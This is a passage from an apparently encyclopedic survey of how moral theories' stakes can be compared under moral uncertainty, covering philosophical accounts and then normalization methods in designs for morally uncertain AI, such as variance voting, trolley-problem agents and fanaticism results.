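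Another reply is to apply structural accounts only to comparable theories and to use some other test to decide which theories those are. This would handle Beth's case, but not that of the two forms of utilitarianism, which are comparable if any theories are. The test would also have to depend on more than structure, because Abel and Beth could give the same scores to the pleasure-only and achievement-only theories, yet only he has reason to compare them. The structuralist would then lose the generality that made the account attractive.

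She could instead defend only a decision rule, as MacAskill and colleagues do with variance voting. None of the five cases counts against such a rule, but it is not an account of how much is really at stake on each theory, and she would have to set it aside wherever a true comparison exists.

Stefan Riedener considers even this retreat ad hoc. If two theories are incomparable, he sees no reason to compare them through a convenient normalization when making decisions. A defender of variance voting can answer that people still have to choose, and that it would be wasteful to ignore what each theory implies about the relative sizes of the differences in value between options.

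### Swamping

Giving up structural comparisons leaves less protection against swamping. Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016; MITE stands for "maximizing intertheoretic expectation") uses average and total utilitarianism to show how extreme the problem can be. Suppose an agent could increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion at the cost of halving average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, total happiness rises from 6 billion to 12 billion, while the average falls by 0.5. If a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness, MEC favors the increase unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism, which leaves a credence of less than about 1 in 12 billion in total utilitarianism.

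Hedden argues that no other choice of unit solves the problem, since changing the unit only changes how large the population increase must be before total utilitarianism determines the verdict. Under narrow normalization, the more probable theory would determine the verdict in this case.

MacAskill and colleagues deny that swamping is evidence against a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done extensive calculations, this hypothesis would have dominated the expected value of going ahead with the test. That was no reason to think the planet's destruction would be less bad. MacAskill and colleagues think high stakes should count in the same way under moral uncertainty.

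They accept that this has large consequences. On one form of utilitarianism, only the roughly 7 billion people who exist now matter. On total utilitarianism, future people matter too, and their expected number is at least in the tens of trillions. If present people have the same value on both views, total utilitarianism will determine almost every decision that affects the long-term future, even for someone who thinks it very unlikely to be true. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that discomfort with this result comes partly from a general problem with maximizing expected value when probabilities are tiny and stakes are huge, which also arises for empirical risks.

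However, the comparison with Teller's hypothesis doesn't fit Hedden's case very well. Physicists were unsure whether the planet would burn, not how bad that would be. In Hedden's case the size of the stakes is in doubt, because a unit of average happiness need not be worth the same as a unit of total happiness. The reply therefore defends comparisons we already have good reason to accept, such as the one based on the value of present people, but it doesn't give us a comparison between average and total utilitarianism.

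### Shared categories of reasons

Tarsney's common-ground account looks for such reasons in the content that theories share, rather than in matching ratios, as Ross and Sepielli had proposed. His main example is Clara, who is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does too. Her two theories give the same account of why pleasure is valuable, so Tarsney takes a unit of pleasure to have the same value on both. He defines a unit of beauty as the amount that is worth one unit of pleasure on the theory that values both. If her credence in that theory is q, then:

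expected value of an option = units of pleasure + q × units of beauty

An option with 4 units of pleasure and 15 of beauty is therefore better than one with 10 units of pleasure alone if q is above 0.4.

Shared content may narrow the possible rates even when it doesn't give an exact one. Tarsney considers a theory that gives people below a threshold of wellbeing twice the weight of people above it. If the reason is that deprivation is an additional evil, the theory gives the badly off more weight than utilitarianism does and the well off the same weight. If the theory offers no reason, it is plausible that the badly off matter at least as much as they do under utilitarianism and the well off no more. The weight of the badly off is then between one and two times their weight under utilitarianism, a range narrow enough to settle many decisions.

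MacAskill and colleagues test the account on someone who divides her credence equally among three theories:

- One values pleasure and knowledge, with a unit of each worth the same.
- Another values knowledge and beauty, again with a unit of each worth the same.
- The last values beauty and pleasure, but a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure.

Holding every kind of value constant across theories leads to a contradiction if a unit of beauty is worth one unit of pleasure on one theory and two on another. Tarsney avoids this by requiring values to be constant only other things being equal. On his view, someone who thinks the value of pleasure differs between theories is irrational unless she has a belief that explains the difference. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that anyone needs beliefs about how theories compare, and they ask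 instead why comparisons hold when they do.

Tarsney's best reply is that he aims only to show that comparisons are sometimes possible, so that incomparability is no argument against weighing moral theories in general. He concedes that groups of comparable theories "may turn out to be few, small, and far between". He has also argued that people already treat values as constant under factual uncertainty. Someone deciding whether to press a button that might save five people or kill ten assumes that the value of pleasure is the same in either case. Riedener doubts that this carries over to moral uncertainty. If the value of pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration, it doesn't depend on what the button does, but we can't infer from this how valuable pleasure would be if beauty also had value.

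### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues look for an explanation in the metaphysics of quantity. Philosophers disagree about what makes one object more massive than another. Comparativists think relations such as "more massive than" are fundamental. Absolutists think each object has its own amount of mass, and these amounts explain the relations. In a world just like ours except that everything has twice the mass, all the relations between objects would be the same, so a comparativist cannot distinguish the two worlds, but an absolutist can.

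The book defends an absolutist view of choiceworthiness. It adapts Brent Mundy's 1987 account, which treats amounts of mass as abstract properties that exist even if no object has them. On the book's universal scale account, an option would have one amount of choiceworthiness if utilitarianism were true and perhaps a different amount if Kantianism were true, and both amounts lie on a single scale. An amplified theory is like a world in which every object's mass is doubled, because the relations between options are the same but the amounts are different.

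This account explains what makes a comparison true, but not which comparisons are true. For any theory and any positive number k, there is another theory with the same ranking and k times as much at stake. MacAskill and colleagues think we should divide our credence among these versions using the ordinary methods of moral philosophy. For example, they find it implausible that an extra year of life for someone in a rich country is a million times as valuable on prioritarianism as on utilitarianism.

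But swamping can return here, because an implausible version with enormous stakes can dominate the expectation. Suppose someone gives this million-fold version only 1/10,000 of her credence in prioritarianism, and the rest to a version that matches utilitarianism. The average multiplier is then about 101 rather than 1.

Riedener questions whether amplification on its own means anything. He imagines two people who think that only pleasure is valuable and who agree about the relative importance of everything, but one has stronger feelings about all of it. If a theory includes absolute amounts of value that determine how strongly people should feel, at least one of the two must be mistaken. Riedener thinks they differ only in how emotional they are.

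This objection is weaker against Benthamite and kinship utilitarianism, because they give different explanations of why people matter. If amplification makes sense only when the explanations differ in this way, structural accounts still face a problem, but so does the claim that every theory has a distinct version for every k.

In defence of absolutism, MacAskill and colleagues argue that it also makes sense of ordinary remarks such as "this is better than I thought it was", which compare a real value with an imagined one. They add that anyone who already accepts moral facts has little reason to object to moral properties. Tarsney asked whether two people could have the same credences except that everything matters twice as much according to all of one person's theories. They accept that this is possible, and answer that the amounts of choiceworthiness in the actual world determine which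 scale a person's beliefs are about.

### Comparisons based on what to do

Riedener's own view, which he introduced in 2019 and developed in 2021, starts from what people should do when they are uncertain. Suppose someone has a credence of 99% in a theory on which all animals' welfare counts and 1% in a theory on which only human welfare counts. She can give a million animals long, happy lives, but one person will then suffer a hangnail. If she doesn't, the animals will live in agony and the person will be spared. She should clearly choose the happy lives, even though this is worse on the humans-only theory. Riedener argues that if such judgments can be correct, at least some comparisons between theories must hold.

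For Riedener, a claim about how theories compare is a claim about how much weight each should have in decisions under moral uncertainty. Suppose someone has a credence of 10% in one theory and 90% in another, and should still do what is best on the less probable theory. Given MEC, the difference at stake on that theory must be at least nine times as large as the difference on the other. Riedener calls his view constructivism because the correct weights are those that an ideal deliberation would produce if it followed certain norms for forming beliefs. The view does not require a scale of value that exists independently of people who are morally uncertain.

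MacAskill and colleagues think an approach of this kind reverses the order of explanation. They make this objection to a similar proposal by Ross, which Riedener had also endorsed. Their example is Kate, who has 20% credence in Peter Singer's view that she has a strong obligation to give much of her money to people in extreme poverty, and 80% credence in common-sense views about how to spend it. It seems right for her to give, but we think so because much more is at stake on Singer's view. We do not first judge that she should give and then infer the stakes from that judgment.

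Riedener replies that the comparison and the judgment about what to do are the same fact, so neither has to explain the other. The judgment can still have a deeper explanation, which constructivism supplies. He also argues that the critics need an independent idea of the size of a difference in value. This is hard to find even within one theory, where claims about size may just be claims about which gambles are equally good. The universal scale account avoids this reply by treating amounts of choiceworthiness as basic, though Riedener would doubt that we understand them.

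Constructivism is less helpful when someone has no idea what she should do, since she can't work out the comparison first and then use it to decide. The answer has to come from the norms of deliberation, and it may be imprecise. Riedener accepts this, and thinks we can probably make only a rough comparison between a theory on which only beauty has value and one on which only welfare does.

### Doing without some or all comparisons

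Tarsney suggests that people could weigh comparable theories together and use a different method between groups that are incomparable. Someone unsure whether utilitarianism or Kantianism is true, and unsure which things have value if utilitarianism is true, could first find the best option across the versions of utilitarianism. She might then have to guess whether utilitarianism or Kantianism is more likely to be right. Guessing would bring back the problem with sequences of choices that Gustafsson found in My Favourite Theory. She could instead use variance normalization at this step.

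In 2020 the philosopher Jennifer Carr proposed a way of maximizing expected value without comparing theories. Aboodi explains in a reply that Carr neither defends such comparisons nor wants to rely on them. Carr describes a person's uncertainty without dividing it into whole theories. But to calculate an expected value, the person still has to put the different values that an option might have on one scale. Someone who is unsure whether animals matter, for example, needs to know how the value of saving an animal if animals matter compares with the value of saving a human if they don't.

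## Normalization in designs for morally uncertain AI, 2017 to 2026

A person can weigh moral theories without settling exactly how their scales compare, but a program that adds up the theories' scores can't, because its total depends on the size of the numbers entered. Leaving the numbers as they are also sets an exchange rate between the theories, even though nobody chose it. Programmers must therefore decide how to scale two theories even if they think there is no fact about how the theories compare.

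### The first proposals

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian argued that designers should respond to moral disagreement by building morally uncertain machines. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, set out his procedure in four steps. The machine first merges comparable theories into one by taking the credence-weighted average of their scores. It then gives Borda scores to theories that only rank options. Next it divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation. Finally, it multiplies the results by the credences and adds them up.

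Bogosian wanted to calculate the standard deviation over a "general set" of representative actions, not just those currently available, so that a decision could be minor on one theory and major on another. This is a form of broad normalization. One of his suggestions was to set the credence in each theory to the share of philosophers who endorse it.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had worked on normalization with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, was less sure that variance was the right choice. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, posted online by July 2018, he compared five methods: range, max-mean, mean-min, variance and mean absolute difference. He applied them to policies, which are complete plans for what an agent will do in each situation. He wrote that in a certain sense "this work failed", because no method was clearly better than the others in every way.

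Although Armstrong called range normalization the "dumbest" method, it had the best formal properties. For example, duplicating a policy doesn't affect it. But he saw no good reason why the worst possible outcome should matter, and he worried that a method that depends on it would invite extortion. He found max-mean the most appealing, since an agent's job is to get from the result of a random policy to the result of the best one.

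His main worry about variance was that irrelevant information can change it. Suppose an agent will learn which of several worlds it is in before it acts, and all its policies have equal weight. If we split one world into two equally likely versions that differ only in the color of a distant star, the agent's policies can choose differently in the two versions. The differences partly cancel out, which halves that world's contribution to each theory's variance. If all of a theory's stakes lie in that world, its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √2, and normalization gives the theory about 41% more influence.

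A commenter on the post made a practical point in favor of variance. A machine usually can't list all its possible policies to find the best and worst, but it can estimate a variance from a sample.

### Trolley problems in a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) were the first to build and test such a system, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The simplest way to make the agent morally uncertain is to apply MEC by setting the reward for each action to its expected choiceworthiness.

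They tested this reward on a small grid in which a trolley is heading for X people. The agent can do nothing or stand on a switch that diverts the trolley towards one bystander. The utilitarian score is minus the number of people harmed. The deontological score is −1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for doing nothing, because deontology here counts only harm that the agent causes. A "boosted" version replaces −1 with −10, which leaves deontology's ranking of options and gambles unchanged.

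With five people on the track, diverting the trolley is better by 4 on utilitarianism and worse by 1 on deontology, so the agent should divert if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. With boosted deontology, the threshold rises to 71%. Ecoffet and Lehman regard this jump as a defect because they think there is no fact about which version has the right scale. On the universal scale account, boosted deontology could be a separate, amplified theory, and the jump would be correct.

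To avoid depending on scale, they adopted a version of equal say that they call proportional say. They compared two ways of implementing it.

In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to spend for or against actions over an episode. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. Weighting the budgets instead can create a problem like that of duplicate options. Suppose each theory's budget equals its credence, and a vote uses up budget equal to the square of its size. A theory with 40% credence can then cast √0.4, or about 0.63, votes, and loses to a rival with 60%, which can cast 0.77. But if someone divides the first theory into two variants with 20% each, they can cast 0.89 between them and win.

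The other method is variance voting. Let Q be the total choiceworthiness that a theory assigns, on average, to taking an action now and then following the agent's policy. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of:

sum over theories of credence × (Q − mean Q of the available actions) ÷ standard deviation

The method computes the standard deviation by averaging the variance over all the situations the agent encounters. It is therefore close to the broad normalization that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer, but its weights come from the agent's own behavior instead of a fundamental prior.

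Ecoffet and Lehman also derive variance voting from Nash voting. They assume that each theory's votes must be a rescaled copy of its scores, that votes cost the square of their size, and that the sequence of situations is fixed. A theory that uses its whole budget then divides its scores by this standard deviation. As with the geometric argument for variance, the result depends on the choice of measure. If votes cost their absolute size, the theory divides its scores by their average distance from the median instead. Ecoffet and Lehman used absolute costs in their main Nash voting experiments because the results were more stable.

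### Where the agents compromised

In the basic trolley problem, the stakes did not affect the result of Nash voting. The theory with more credence won, because each program used its whole budget to vote for its preferred action, however little was at stake. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second, and the stakes began to affect the result.

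Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even with one problem, because X varied between 1 and 10 across episodes and the standard deviation was an average over all of them. Narrow variance normalization over two options, by contrast, follows the more probable theory whatever the stakes. In a simplified version with a single choice and X drawn evenly from 1 to 10, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 84% when X is 2, 57% when X is 5 and 37% when X is 10.

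A harder problem added a third option:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is never the best option under deontology, or under utilitarianism when X is above 1, but it is a reasonable compromise. Nash voting essentially never chose it. Variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close, and over a wider range of credences as X rose. Nash voting sometimes produced compromises when the programs had trained without knowing which theory they would face, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem.

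With equal credences, adding the raw scores in the table also favors diverting the trolley whenever X is above 3, so this result doesn't specifically support variance. Ecoffet and Lehman didn't test range normalization or any of the other methods, so their experiments don't show which method is best. They also used only one training run for each variant.

Variance voting did badly on a version of the basic problem with an added "doomsday" action, which scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. The agent never chose this action, but adding it often made the agent do nothing when it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. The extra option increases the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones, so the lives on the track count for less after rescaling. In the simplified version with five people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed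 for the agent to save them rises from 57% to 89%. Range normalization would give nearly the same figure, 88%.

The designer could delete doomsday from the list of options, since it is the worst option on both theories. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the designer would have to restore it if the agent had even a tiny credence in a third theory that favored it. Nash voting did not have this problem.

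Another difficulty is that the agent's behavior determines the weights. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two equally probable theories in which taking one action makes the variances 1,252 and 1,300. The first theory then has slightly more influence, and it favors the other action. Taking that action reverses the variances, so the agent switches back, and the learning process never settles. This didn't happen in their trolley problems. A measure independent of the agent's policy would rule it out.

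They accept that a common scale might exist but be hard to find. In that case, they suggest, citing Riedener, designers could ask people what an agent should do in various cases of moral uncertainty and infer the scale from their answers.

### Moral theories as language models

Takeshita and colleagues applied Bogosian's procedure to text. They trained three copies of the language model DeBERTa-v3 on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue sections of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments by crowdworkers. They weighted the three theories equally because philosophers in a 2020 survey were divided fairly evenly among consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics.

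They dropped Bogosian's general set of actions because representative actions are hard to select, and normalized only across the available actions. When only two actions are available, this narrow normalization ignores how strongly each model favors one of them. If the three models also have equal weights, the procedure is a majority vote among them.

On a separate set of everyday moral judgments, the combined system was right 82.3% of the time, while the individual models scored between 71.5% and 77.1%. Takeshita and colleagues had expected an improvement because combining several models often helps. They didn't try combining the scores without normalization, so we don't know whether normalization contributed to the improvement.

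They also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to judge the system on pairs of actions. Its verdicts matched the students' on 14 of 16 pairs, compared with 13 for Delphi, a model that other researchers had trained on commonsense moral judgments. All three students thought that neither system would help an expert in ethics, because neither gave reasons.

The models also represent the theories only loosely. For the utilitarian section, for example, crowdworkers rated the wellbeing of the person in each sentence, not that of everyone affected.

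In *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021), Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus used a statistical model to represent moral disagreement in society as a small number of classes of people with distinct moral preferences, instead of starting from philosophers' theories. A machine that adds up the classes' scores would still need to put those scores on a common scale.

### Does normalization prevent fanaticism?

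Computer scientists working on this subject often call swamping "fanaticism". Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology.

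| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

MEC sends the robot to the right, although it is 99% confident in a theory that favors the left.

Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most k that then determine the ranking. They prove that MEC is k-fanatical for every k, however small. One alternative is to average each option's scores after discarding the highest and lowest, up to a chosen share of the credence at each end. This rule is not k-fanatical for any k up to that share. Another is to compare the options' median scores, which is not k-fanatical for any k below one half. But with medians, a theory with more than half the credence always determines the ranking, even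 if the stakes are far higher according to the other theories.

Narrow normalization would also solve the robot's problem, because with only two options the more probable theory prevails and the robot goes left. For the same reason, MEC with narrow variance or range normalization is not k-fanatical for any k below one half. Broad normalization protects less against fanaticism, as the case of Sophie and the murderer showed.

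Szabo and colleagues don't consider this remedy because they assume that the scores are already on a common scale. They argue that differences in magnitude "cannot be simply 'normalised away'", and point out that international law prohibits torture whatever the consequences. If deontology really does put thousands of times as much at stake, normalization would hide that. But if the −10,000 is only a programmer's way of representing a strict duty, it isn't evidence about the stakes, and normalization discards nothing of value.

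### Credences that depend on the action

The methods so far give each theory a single credence in any one decision. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that a machine should adjust its credences to the circumstances, and should sometimes use different ones for different actions. For example, they think a robot with too little computing power to predict an action's consequences should give less weight to utilitarianism when evaluating that action.

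They show that this can lead a machine to choose an action that is worse on every theory. In their example, both theories favor the left room:

| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

Under two-level utilitarianism, an agent normally follows rules and calculates consequences only when no rule applies. A rule covers the right room, so the robot's limited computing power doesn't make the theory's score for that room less reliable, and the theory gets most of the credence there. The right room has the higher average because that average depends mostly on two-level utilitarianism, which gives both rooms higher scores.

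Szabo and Modgil prove that the same thing can happen with any rule in a broad class that includes MEC, if context can shift the credences far enough. Roughly, a rule belongs to the class if, whenever one action's score on some theory is higher than another action's score on the same or a different theory, there are credences under which the rule ranks the first action higher.

Normalized MEC can still produce the reversal, although it is not strictly in the class because the definition uses the original scores. Dividing the scores in the table by their standard deviation, 0.5, doubles them, so the right room still wins. If we also subtract each theory's mean, the left room scores 1 and the right room −1 on both theories, and no credences can reverse the order. Subtracting the mean does not affect decisions when each theory has one credence, but it can when credences differ between actions.

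With three options, the reversal can return even after subtracting the mean. Suppose A, B and C score 1, 2 and −3 on one theory and −2, −1 and 3 on the other. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and the same variance, and B is better than A on both theories. If the credences in the two theories are 0.8 and 0.2 for A, and 0.2 and 0.8 for B, then A has an expected score of 0.4 and B has one of −0.4.

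Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a flaw and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups. But the example may be a reason not to adjust credences in this way, because limited computing power makes a robot less certain about the consequences of its actions without making utilitarianism less likely to be true.

### What developers ask of deployed models

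Where Anthropic and OpenAI explain their general approach, they ask their models to use judgment. They don't describe any deployed model that assigns credences to moral theories and adds up the theories' scores.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, generally favors good values and judgment over "strict rules and decision procedures". It encourages Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". That resembles having credences in moral theories, but it includes no method for comparing what is at stake under each. Anthropic hopes that Claude, like a person, can act ethically without first resolving such questions. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Claude's ethical theorizing still matters, because new situations will increasingly arise in which intuition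 is less trustworthy.

Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgment makes a model's behavior less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks clear rules and decision procedures make the most sense where mistakes would be severe, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation.

OpenAI reorganized its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use good judgment where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version has five underlying values, including harm minimization and honesty, and a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers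 direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The chain of command determines whose instructions take priority, but it doesn't establish how much is at stake on different moral theories.
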